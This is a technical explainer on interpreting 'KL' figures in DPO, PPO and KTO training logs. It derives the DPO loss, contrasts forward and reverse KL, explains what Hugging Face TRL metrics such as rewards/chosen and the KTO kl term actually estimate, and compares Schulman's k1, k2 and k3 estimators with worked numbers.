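# Reading KL divergence during direct preference optimisation (DPO) training

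## Background: preference training, the reference model and KL divergence

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example holds a prompt and two responses, one of which a judge preferred. Training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the multi-stage procedure that became widely known with ChatGPT. Zephyr-β adopted DPO in October 2023, and Lambert's textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that followed.

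A DPO run uses two models. The policy, $\pi_\theta$, is the model being trained. DPO compares it with the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is frozen and is usually a copy of the policy from before the run began. The standard measure of how far the policy differs from the reference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. A KL divergence cannot be negative, but DPO logs often contain numbers that people call "the KL", and some of these are negative.

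### The probability of a whole response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a complete response is the product of these, one factor per token:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ is the response tokens before position $t$. The product has no factors for the prompt tokens.

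Products of many small numbers are awkward, so people usually take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. Suppose a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Its probability is 0.09, and its log-probability is −0.69 − 1.61 − 0.11 = −2.41 nats, the nat being the unit for natural logarithms.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so it depends heavily on length. A response of 200 tokens at an average of −1 nat each has a log-probability of −200. If training raises the probability of each token by one per cent, the log-probability of the response goes up by about 2 nats, and the response becomes roughly seven times as likely. A shift of several nats on a long response can therefore reflect a very slight change in how the model writes.

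### From imitation to preference pairs

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes before DPO. The trainer collects prompts with good responses and adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable, token by token. The loss is the negative log-probability of the example responses, averaged over the data. SFT trains the model to imitate the examples, which mostly teaches it the format of an answer.

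*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how the full sequence of fine-tuning stages can change a model's style of response by comparing two models on the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had no fine-tuning, generates George W. Bush's name and then text about senators, executive orders and calendar trivia. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through SFT, preference training and more, produces a two-sentence answer.

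SFT gives the model examples to copy but none to avoid. A preference pair supplies both. It consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (w for "winner") and a rejected response $y_l$ (l for "loser"). Originally, people judged the responses. Lambert writes that in most of the popular datasets of recent years, a strong language model does the rating instead, and the responses often come from models other than the one in training. For both Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two openly documented models of 2025, the chosen responses came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the far smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. A DPO dataset may therefore consist largely of text that the policy would rarely produce, and an average over that text can differ a lot from an average over the policy's own output.

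To train on pairs, one needs a rule that connects the quality of two responses with the chance that a judge prefers one of them. RLHF and DPO both use the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each response has a numerical reward $r(x, y)$, and that the probability of preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

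A reward gap of zero gives each response an even chance of being preferred, a gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88 per cent chance. Raising both rewards by the same amount does not change the prediction, and the derivation of DPO depends on this.

### KL divergence

For one response, the log-ratio is the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models:

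$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

It is positive where the policy gives the response more probability than the reference model does, and negative where it gives less. The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is the expected log-ratio, with the expectation over responses that the policy generates:

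$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The weights in that sum are part of the definition. Each response counts in proportion to how often the policy would write it.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model assigns them equal probability, and training has raised the policy's probability of A.

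| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.9 | +0.588 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.609 |

The KL divergence is 0.9 × 0.588 + 0.1 × (−1.609) = 0.368 nats. B's log-ratio is negative and larger in magnitude than A's, but its weight is only 0.1.

This happens in general. Probabilities sum to one, so the policy can raise some responses only by lowering others, and the ones it has raised are the ones it now generates more often. The positive terms get the heavier weights. The proof takes one line and uses the fact that $\log z \le z - 1$ for every positive $z$. Summing over the responses that the policy can produce,

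$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} \le \sum_y \pi_\theta \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}} - \sum_y \pi_\theta \le 0$$

The last step holds because the policy's probabilities sum to one, and the reference model's probabilities for the same responses sum to at most one. The divergence is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

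The proof holds only when the log-ratios are weighted by the policy's own probabilities. Weighting the same two log-ratios by the reference model's probabilities gives 0.5 × 0.588 + 0.5 × (−1.609) = −0.511. This is minus the KL divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which is 0.511 and so also non-negative. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is usually called reverse KL, and $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ is usually called forward KL.

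The gap between 0.368 and 0.511 can become much larger. If training continues until the policy gives B a probability of only 0.001, reverse KL rises to 0.685, while forward KL reaches 2.76. Reverse KL can never exceed 0.693 (the logarithm of 2) in this example, but forward KL has no upper limit. A policy can therefore almost completely abandon half of what the reference model would have written, and reverse KL barely rises as the last of that probability disappears. If the two models are swapped, so that the reference model gives B 0.001 and the policy gives it 0.5, reverse KL is 2.76. Lambert explains in *Regularization* that reverse KL is large when the new model places substantial probability where the reference model places little, and forward KL is large when the new model fails to cover what the reference model considers likely. A true distance would be the same in both directions,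 and Lambert warns that the common phrase "KL distance" is colloquial.

(Some texts, including part of that same chapter, use "forward" and "reverse" relative to an ideal target policy and not to the reference model. It is worth checking which two distributions an author has in mind.)

### The objective behind DPO

In RLHF, preference pairs first serve to train a reward model, a separate network that assigns a score $r(x, y)$ to a response. The policy then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so as to raise the scores. Left to itself, this process goes too far, because the reward model is only an imperfect substitute for human judgement. Lambert lists what the results can look like: repeated text, sudden switches of language, mathematical reasoning that one can follow to an extremely wrong answer. The usual remedy is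 to charge the policy for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

This is expected reward minus $\beta$ times reverse KL, averaged over the prompts in a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward each nat of divergence cancels, so at $\beta = 0.1$, ten nats cancel one unit of reward.

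Rafailov and colleagues use this objective to derive a loss that needs neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The derivation takes four steps.

**The optimal policy.** Both parts of the objective are averages over responses from $\pi$, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into the minimisation of

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) - r(x, y)/\beta\big]$$

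Now define a new distribution by taking the reference model, multiplying each response's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and dividing by whatever number makes the total one again:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big) \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \exp\big(r(x, y)/\beta\big) \, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

With this definition, the quantity to minimise equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The $\log Z(x)$ term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL term is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum.

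In the two-response example, suppose the reference model still gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each, A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 0.5$. The optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.88. Its expected reward is 0.88 and its reverse KL is 0.33, so its value on the objective is 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.33, or about 0.72. A policy identical to the reference model has a value of 0.50. A policy that always answers A has an expected reward of 1 but a KL of 0.69, so its value is 0.65.

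**The reward in terms of the policy.** The formula for $\pi^*$ also runs backwards. Take logarithms, rearrange, and the reward comes out as

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

which is $\beta$ times the log-ratio plus a constant that depends on the prompt alone. In the example, $\beta$ times the log-ratio is 0.28 for A and −0.72 for B, and the constant is 0.72. Adding it gives back the rewards of 1 and 0. Notice that B's log-ratio is negative even though its reward is not. It only has to be worse than the alternative.

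$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it for a real model because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{1000}$ sequences of length 200. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. In the example, the difference is 0.28 − (−0.72) = 1, as it should be, and the predicted chance that a judge prefers A is 73 per cent.

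**The loss.** What remains is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ and choose its parameters so that the preferences in the data become as probable as possible. That gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio of response $y$, and the expectation is over the preference pairs in the data.

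The implicit reward of a response is $\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which DPO software logs as a "reward". The margin is the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and the loss for a pair, $-\log \sigma(\text{margin})$, depends only on this margin. If the reference model is the starting checkpoint, every log-ratio and margin is zero at the first step, so the loss starts at 0.693 and falls as the margins grow.

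### Where the KL went

The DPO derivation starts from an objective with an explicit KL term, which does not appear in the final loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as ["implicitly integrated through the use of the reference model"].

That wording, from *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, fairly describes where the loss came from, but readers can easily take it to mean more than that. The reference model enters the loss only through the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair. Reverse KL requires averaging the log-ratio over the policy's own output, and the loss contains no such average.

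For a fixed reward and reference model, $\beta$ determines the exact optimum $\pi^*$ and therefore its KL distance from the reference. Lambert goes further and writes that in DPO $\beta$ sets the KL distance explicitly, but a real run takes a limited number of gradient steps on a limited set of pairs and stops somewhere other than $\pi^*$. Two runs with the same $\beta$ but different learning rates can end at quite different divergences. Calling DPO's policy "optimal" also places no limit on how far it has moved, because any policy is the exact optimum of the KL-regularised objective for its own implicit reward (putting that reward into the formula for $\pi^*$ makes $Z(x)$ equal 1 and gives back $\pi_\theta$).

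For each pair, DPO needs the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses under both the policy and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so its log-probabilities can be computed once before training and stored. The policy doesn't have to generate any text. Rafailov and colleagues count this as one of DPO's advantages over RLHF, in which the policy must generate new responses throughout training. In RLHF, those same responses can also be used to estimate the KL divergence with little extra computation.

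In DPO, estimating KL takes additional work, separate from computing the loss. *Direct Preference Optimization* evaluated the policy on a set of test prompts every 100 training steps and measured its KL from the reference model on those prompts.

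## Identifying which quantity the log reports

Almost every number people call "the KL" in a preference-training log is an average of log-ratios over some set of responses. Libraries compute the log-ratio in much the same way but take the responses from different sources, and the source determines what the average estimates and whether it can be negative.

### The mean log-ratio over any set of responses

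Let $p$ be the distribution that produced the responses to a prompt. It might be the policy, the reference model, a group of human writers or some other language model. Adding and subtracting $\log p(y \mid x)$ inside the average gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

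as long as both divergences are finite.

Lambert's decomposition of KL divergence gives another reading of the same identity. It splits the divergence from a data distribution to a model into the negative entropy of the data, which training cannot change, and the SFT loss on that data. Subtracting the policy's divergence from the reference model's cancels the entropy, so the mean log-ratio is the reference model's SFT loss on these responses minus the policy's, with each loss summed over the tokens of a response. The policy predicts text from $p$ better than the reference model does if this value is positive, and worse if it is negative. Computing the difference does not require knowing $p$, although computing either divergence separately would.

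If the policy generated the responses, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$ is zero and the mean log-ratio equals reverse KL, which is never negative. If the reference model generated them, $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$ is zero and the mean log-ratio equals minus forward KL, which is never positive. If they came from any other source, both terms are usually nonzero and either can be larger.

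The earlier example with two responses, where the log-ratios were +0.588 for A and −1.609 for B, shows how the sign changes. Only the writer varies:

| Share of A in the writer's responses | Mean log-ratio (nats) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (same as the reference model) | −0.511 |
| 0.7 | −0.071 |
| 0.8 | +0.148 |
| 0.9 (same as the policy) | +0.368 |
| 1.0 | +0.588 |

When a writer produces A 70 per cent of the time, the mean log-ratio is negative even though training moved the policy towards A. The policy moved too far. It now gives B a probability of only 0.1, which predicts this writer worse than the reference model's 0.5. For a writer who always produces A, the mean is higher than the reverse KL, which is still 0.368. An average over text the policy didn't generate therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on the KL.

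Preference data usually can't be treated as a sample from the reference model, even when the reference model generated it. If a judge picks the better of two responses sampled from the reference model for each prompt, the chosen responses no longer follow that model's distribution. The chosen and rejected responses together still do, provided that nobody discarded any pairs. Only in that case does the average log-ratio over all the responses estimate minus forward KL. It is safer to compute this average on held-out pairs, because training changes the policy's probabilities most directly on the responses it trains on.

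### What DPO trainers log

TRL is Hugging Face's library for fine-tuning language models after pretraining. The list of metrics in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the documentation for its DPO code, contains no KL divergence at all. These are the entries that people most often take for one:

- `rewards/chosen` and `rewards/rejected` are the average implicit rewards, so each is $\beta$ times a mean log-ratio over responses in the dataset. Either can have either sign.
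- `rewards/margins` is the average of the chosen reward minus the rejected reward. It compares two sets of text that the policy did not generate for the purpose.
- `rewards/accuracies` is the fraction of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. It lies between 0 and 1, and a change of $\beta$ in the formula would leave it as it was.
- `logps/chosen` and `logps/rejected` are average log-probabilities under the policy alone. The reference model plays no part in them.

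A log-probability cannot be positive, so `logps/chosen` is negative throughout any run. A model that DPO has not yet changed could produce a value of −1200 on long responses, so that value is not by itself evidence of a large KL.

A results table on AlphaNeural, a site that hosts language models, shows how these columns are related. Between steps 10 and 20, `logps/chosen` rose by 12.68 nats, from −1201.92 to −1189.24, while `rewards/chosen` rose by 1.268, from 0.811 to 2.079. The reward rose by a tenth as much, so $\beta$ was 0.1. The rejected responses give the same ratio, with gains of 7.53 and 0.753. They had also become more probable than under the reference model, since `rewards/rejected` was positive, at 1.23. Dividing the chosen reward at step 20 by $\beta$ gives a mean log-ratio of 20.8 nats. This is how much better the policy predicted the chosen responses than the reference model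 did, and it could be far from the KL on the policy's own output.

The comparison works because those columns come from a validation set, where the responses stay the same between evaluations. In a training log, each interval covers different pairs, so `logps/chosen` can jump just because a batch contains longer responses. *DPOMetric* in Twinkle, another training library, avoids this problem by logging the reference model's log-probabilities as well as the policy's. Subtracting the reference model's from the policy's gives the mean log-ratio without needing $\beta$.

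It also helps to check which reference model the run used. If the user supplies none, Hugging Face's trainer uses the model as it was before DPO began, so the rewards should start at or very near zero. A first value far from zero suggests that the user supplied a different reference. According to the copy of the documentation on Mintlify, the library's `sync_ref_model` option periodically blends the policy into the reference model. With that option on, the rewards no longer measure how far the policy has moved from the starting checkpoint, and they can shrink while the policy keeps moving.

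### What PPO logs

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that many RLHF systems use, generates responses from the policy during training, and these are the responses needed to measure reverse KL. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* logs reverse KL as `objective/kl`, the mean KL divergence between the current policy and the reference policy.

The calculation for estimating reverse KL is very similar to the one in DPO. Sample code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, a companion to Lambert's textbook, generates text with the policy, finds the log-probability of each generated token under the policy and the reference model, sums over tokens and subtracts. A DPO trainer does the same arithmetic on responses from a file. The sample code's result is an estimate of reverse KL because the policy generated the text.

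PPO logs contain a second KL metric, which Hugging Face calls `policy/approxkl_avg`. It compares the policy before and after an update and, according to the documentation, is not the same as `objective/kl`. The per-update value can stay tiny for a whole run while thousands of small updates move the policy far from the reference model.

The KL also appears in the log as a penalty. Hugging Face defines `objective/non_score_reward` as $\beta$ times the KL summed over the tokens of each response. The default $\beta$ is 0.05, so a penalty of 0.6 corresponds to a KL of 12 nats.

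### What KTO logs

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) is a relative of DPO for data without pairs. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced it. Each response has a label, desirable or undesirable, and the loss for a desirable response is

$$\lambda_D \Big(1 - \sigma\big(\beta \, (\log \tfrac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - z_0)\big)\Big)$$

where $\lambda_D$ is a weight and $z_0$ is a reference point for the log-ratio. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a log-ratio of 10 nats, the sigmoid equals 0.73 if $z_0$ is 0 and 0.50 if $z_0$ is 10. In other words, the loss gives credit for a rise in probability only relative to $z_0$. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on another preference-training method, calls this point "effectively the KL divergence". TRL logs its estimate of it under the plain name `kl`, so a KTO log has a curve that looks like exactly what someone worried about drift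 would want.

However, the policy does not generate the responses behind that curve. The trainer pairs each prompt with a mismatched response from elsewhere in the batch, as Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* explains. In an August 2025 copy of the source code, Hugging Face's *kto trainer*, the first prompt in a batch of four gets the fourth response, the second prompt gets the first response, and so on. The code sums each mismatched response's token log-probabilities under the policy and under the reference model, subtracts the reference sum from the policy sum, and averages the differences over the batch. If the average is negative, the code replaces it with zero.

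By the identity above, the average before that last step is $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, where $q$ is the distribution of answers to other people's questions. This difference can be positive or negative. It would tend to rise if training made the policy favour a certain style of answer whatever the question, and to fall if training made the policy stick more closely to the question, though reverse KL would be positive in both cases.

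Setting negative values to zero hides this. A stretch of zeros in the log could mean that the policy has barely moved, or that the mean log-ratio on mismatched responses is well below zero. Setting negative values to zero also biases the averages upward. If two successive batches give −4 and +2 nats, their mean is −1, but the code stores 0 and 2 and the log shows +1. The current documentation describes the same mismatched pairing but doesn't mention that negative values are set to zero, so readers may want to search the installed version for `clamp(min=0)`.

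$z_0$ can still be a useful part of the loss. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it, scores fell by 3.6 points on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That is decent evidence that $z_0$ helps training, but it does not test whether $z_0$ is close to the true KL. The 2025 code also blocks gradients through $z_0$, so KTO uses it as a reference point in the loss but does not directly minimise it.

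Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step because small batches give a poor estimate. A larger batch reduces the noise but doesn't change who wrote the responses, so `kl` would still not be reverse KL.

In both KTO and DPO, the trainer computes the reward margin on labelled responses from the dataset, not on responses newly generated by the policy. A rising margin therefore does not by itself show that the model is "generating better responses over time", although the KTO documentation also describes it as a sign of this.

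### Converting between units and signs

Even with the right source of responses in mind, it is easy to misread a number by a factor of ten or more.

Dividing an implicit reward by $\beta$ gives a log-ratio in nats, but some logs apply this factor inconsistently. The sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* for its Tinker training service has a chosen reward of 0.053621, a rejected reward of 0.032152 and a margin of 0.002147. The guide defines the margin as the average difference between the two rewards, but that difference is 0.021469, ten times the logged margin. An extra multiplication by $\beta = 0.1$ would explain the discrepancy.

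The average margin can be checked against the loss in the same log. The function $-\log \sigma(m)$ is convex, so the average loss over a set of pairs is at least the loss at their average margin. If the average margin were 0.0021, the loss would have to be at least 0.6921, but the logged loss is 0.6838. An average margin of 0.0215 requires a loss of at least 0.6825, which is consistent with the log. The same check works on any log of the standard DPO loss, if the loss and the margin cover the same pairs.

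Log-ratios in DPO are sums over tokens, but some libraries let the user switch to means. A sum of 20 nats on a 200-token response is 0.1 nats per token, so the same log-ratio can look large or small depending on which is logged. NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.algorithms.dpo* has a setting called `preference_average_log_probs`, and TRL has a loss type, `sigmoid_norm`, that divides by the number of tokens. Hugging Face describes `logps/chosen` as the average log-probability assigned "to the tokens", which could be mistaken for a per-token mean. The magnitude usually shows which is reported, since a fluent response averages perhaps −0.5 to −3 nats per token and a sum runs to hundreds.

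Dividing each response's log-ratio by its length before averaging can change the sign of the result. In the two-response example, suppose that A has ten tokens and B has one. If the policy generates the responses, the expected result is 0.9 × 0.0588 − 0.1 × 1.609 = −0.108, although reverse KL is +0.368. The sign changes because short responses get extra weight, so the weights are no longer the policy's own probabilities. Dividing the total log-ratio of all the responses by their total number of tokens avoids this.

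Some code **subtracts in the opposite order**, reference minus policy. For example, PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate* takes the target distribution's log-probability minus that of the distribution the tokens were sampled from. When it is used to measure reverse KL, the target is the reference model, so this difference is the negative of the log-ratio. If someone logs its plain average on the policy's own responses, the curve starts at zero and falls as the policy moves away from the reference. If a curve measured on sampled responses falls steadily, by much more than the scatter between batches, its sign is most likely reversed.

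PyTorch's function never returns a negative number, because every term of the estimator it uses (k3) is at least zero. Its documentation warns that on tokens from any other source the result "no longer estimates either KL divergence", though it remains non-negative. Applied to chosen responses from a dataset, the function would produce a plausible-looking positive curve that is not a KL estimate.

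### A chosen reward of +15 and a rejected reward of −35

In the Hugging Face forum thread *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user asked what it meant that `rewards/chosen` had climbed to 15 and `rewards/rejected` had fallen to −35. The reply correctly explained that these metrics are scaled differences between the policy's and the reference model's log-probabilities. The scale factor is $\beta$, which the user did not mention. Its default is 0.1 in both TRL and PyTorch's *DPOLoss*. At that value, the mean log-ratios would be +150 nats for chosen responses and −350 nats for rejected ones.

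A log-ratio of +150 nats makes a response about $10^{65}$ times as probable as it was under the reference model, and −350 makes it about $10^{152}$ times less probable. These changes are large but possible, because they are spread over many tokens. In a response of 500 tokens, +150 nats is 0.3 per token, so each token of a chosen response has become about 1.35 times as probable (a geometric average). The rejected responses lost 0.7 nats per token, which roughly halves the probability of each token. Since no log-probability can exceed zero, a response can gain 150 nats only if the reference model gave it a log-probability of −150 or less.

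The average margin is 50. A pair with that margin has a DPO loss of about $2 \times 10^{-22}$ and a similarly negligible gradient. Unless many pairs have much smaller margins, further training on the same data would have barely changed the model.

None of these figures is a KL divergence. The average of +150 and −350, −100 nats, would estimate the negative of the forward KL if the pairs were unfiltered, held-out samples from the reference model, but the user did not say where the responses came from. The figures can't be used to calculate the reverse KL either, because the policy may now mostly write responses that are in neither column. Rewards are converted to nats by dividing by $\beta$, so the same rewards would be +30 and −70 nats at $\beta = 0.5$, and +1500 and −3500 nats at $\beta = 0.01$.

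The table below lists the quantities by source. "Better" here means a higher average log-probability, in nats per response.

| Quantity | Who produced the responses | What its average estimates | Can it be negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `rewards/chosen` ÷ β (DPO) | Whoever wrote the chosen responses in the dataset | How much better the policy predicts them than the reference model does | Yes |
| `rewards/rejected` ÷ β (DPO) | Whoever wrote the rejected responses | The same, for rejected responses | Yes |
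| `rewards/margins` ÷ β (DPO) | Both | The chosen mean log-ratio minus the rejected one | Yes |
| `logps/chosen`, `logps/rejected` (DPO) | As for the rewards | The policy's log-probability, with no comparison to the reference model | Always zero or below |
| `objective/kl` (PPO) | The policy | Reverse KL | The KL cannot; an estimate from a finite batch can |
| `policy/approxkl_avg` (PPO) | A recent version of the policy | Divergence between consecutive policies | The divergence cannot; an estimate may, depending on the formula |
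| `kl` (KTO) | Writers of dataset responses to other prompts | Neither reverse nor forward KL | Yes, unless the code sets negative values to zero |
| Mean log-ratio on reference samples (not a standard metric) | The reference model | Minus forward KL | The exact mean is always zero or below |

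## Measuring KL on the policy's own responses, and why the estimate can be negative

The sampled KL estimates reverse KL during a DPO run. It is the average log-ratio of the policy's own responses to prompts that the run did not train on. Reverse KL cannot be negative, but the average over one batch can be, by chance or because the scored text did not come from the policy itself.

### Three estimators

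Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three formulas that are now common in training libraries. Each takes a response sampled from the policy and uses the ratio $r = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) / \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which has nothing to do with the reward $r(x, y)$:

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = r - 1 - \log r$$

$k_1$ is just the log-ratio. Its expected value is reverse KL, so it is unbiased, and a single value can have either sign.

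$k_2$ squares the log-ratio, so it can't be negative. When the two models are close, it varies much less than $k_1$ and is only slightly biased, but the bias is large when they are far apart.

$k_3$ is $k_1$ plus the term $r - 1$. The average of $r$ over the policy's own responses is 1, because $\sum_y \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}} = 1$ (provided the policy can produce everything the reference model can). The extra term therefore averages to zero, so $k_3$ is also unbiased. The extra term is low where $k_1$ is high, so the two partly cancel and the total varies less. $k_3$ is also never negative, because $\log r \le r - 1$, the same inequality used to prove that KL is non-negative.

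Suppose the policy gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

| | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | +0.223 | 0.0249 | 0.0231 |
| Response B | −0.182 | 0.0166 | 0.0177 |
| Mean under the policy | 0.0204 | 0.0208 | 0.0204 |
| Standard deviation | 0.203 | 0.0041 | 0.0027 |

The true KL is 0.0204 nats. $k_1$ has the right mean, but its standard deviation is ten times that mean and 74 times the standard deviation of $k_3$.

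Schulman attributed the high variance of $k_1$ to the fact that it is negative for half of the samples. Zhang (2025), in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens*, objects that sign changes alone don't make variance high, and attributes it partly to occasional extreme values. The objection seems right, but $k_1$ is still very noisy in the example, which has no extreme values. A simpler explanation is that if the policy's probabilities differ from the reference model's by a fraction $\varepsilon$, the log-ratios are about $\varepsilon$ in size, while their average, the KL divergence, is only about $\varepsilon^2/2$. The noise in $k_1$ therefore grows relative to the KL as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. In the example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, so the log-ratios are about 0.2 in size and the KL is about 0.02.

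Schulman tested the formulas on ten million draws from pairs of normal distributions. At a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the KL, compared with 1.42 times for $k_2$ and $k_3$, and the bias of $k_2$ was 0.2 per cent. At a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations of $k_1$, $k_2$ and $k_3$ were 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the KL, and the bias of $k_2$ was 25 per cent. Schulman concluded that $k_3$ looked strictly better than $k_2$. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) found the same pattern in a small tabular experiment, where $k_2$ had a lower squared error than $k_1$ with few samples but a higher one with many, because of its bias.

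The estimator $k_3$ is not the best choice everywhere, because its advantage at 0.5 nats disappears at larger divergences, and 0.5 nats is tiny for a whole response. In Schulman's setting, the variance of $k_1$ is $2\,\mathrm{KL}$ and that of $k_3$ is $e^{2\,\mathrm{KL}} - 1 - 2\,\mathrm{KL}$.

| True KL (nats) | Standard deviation of $k_1$ | Standard deviation of $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.007 |
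| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 148 |

The two are equally noisy at about 0.63 nats, and beyond that $k_3$ is noisier because of $r$. The average of $r$ is 1, but at a large divergence nearly all responses have an $r$ close to 0, and the average depends on very rare responses with an enormous $r$. A sample without any of these gives an average $k_3$ of roughly $k_1 - 1$, a nat too low.

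Libraries mostly avoid this by working token by token. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual code, which computes an estimate for each token from the two models' next-token probabilities and adds these up over the response. This leaves $k_1$ unchanged, because the token log-ratios sum to the response's log-ratio, but it changes $k_3$ a lot. $k_3$ works well when the divergence is small, as it usually is at a single token, and the sum still has reverse KL as its expected value. A log entry named `k3` could be either the per-token sum or the whole-response estimate, and the two behave very differently on long responses.

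### How often chance alone gives a negative number

In the example, a batch of 64 responses has a negative average $k_1$ if it contains 28 or fewer As. This happens in 19 per cent of batches even when nothing is wrong. $k_3$ would be positive in every batch.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the individual values divided by the square root of the number of values. For 64 responses it is 0.203/8 = 0.025 nats, slightly more than the KL. With 400 responses the standard error falls to 0.010, and a negative average occurs about once in 50 batches.

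Chance is a good explanation for a negative average at the very start of a run, when the policy has hardly moved, but a poor one for a policy whose KL should be several nats. When each token's probabilities have changed only a little, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL, as in Schulman's normal distributions. With $n$ responses, the KL is then about $\sqrt{n\,\mathrm{KL}/2}$ standard errors above zero. For 64 responses, that is 0.8 standard errors at a KL of 0.02 nats, 4 at 0.5 nats and more than 12 at 5 nats.

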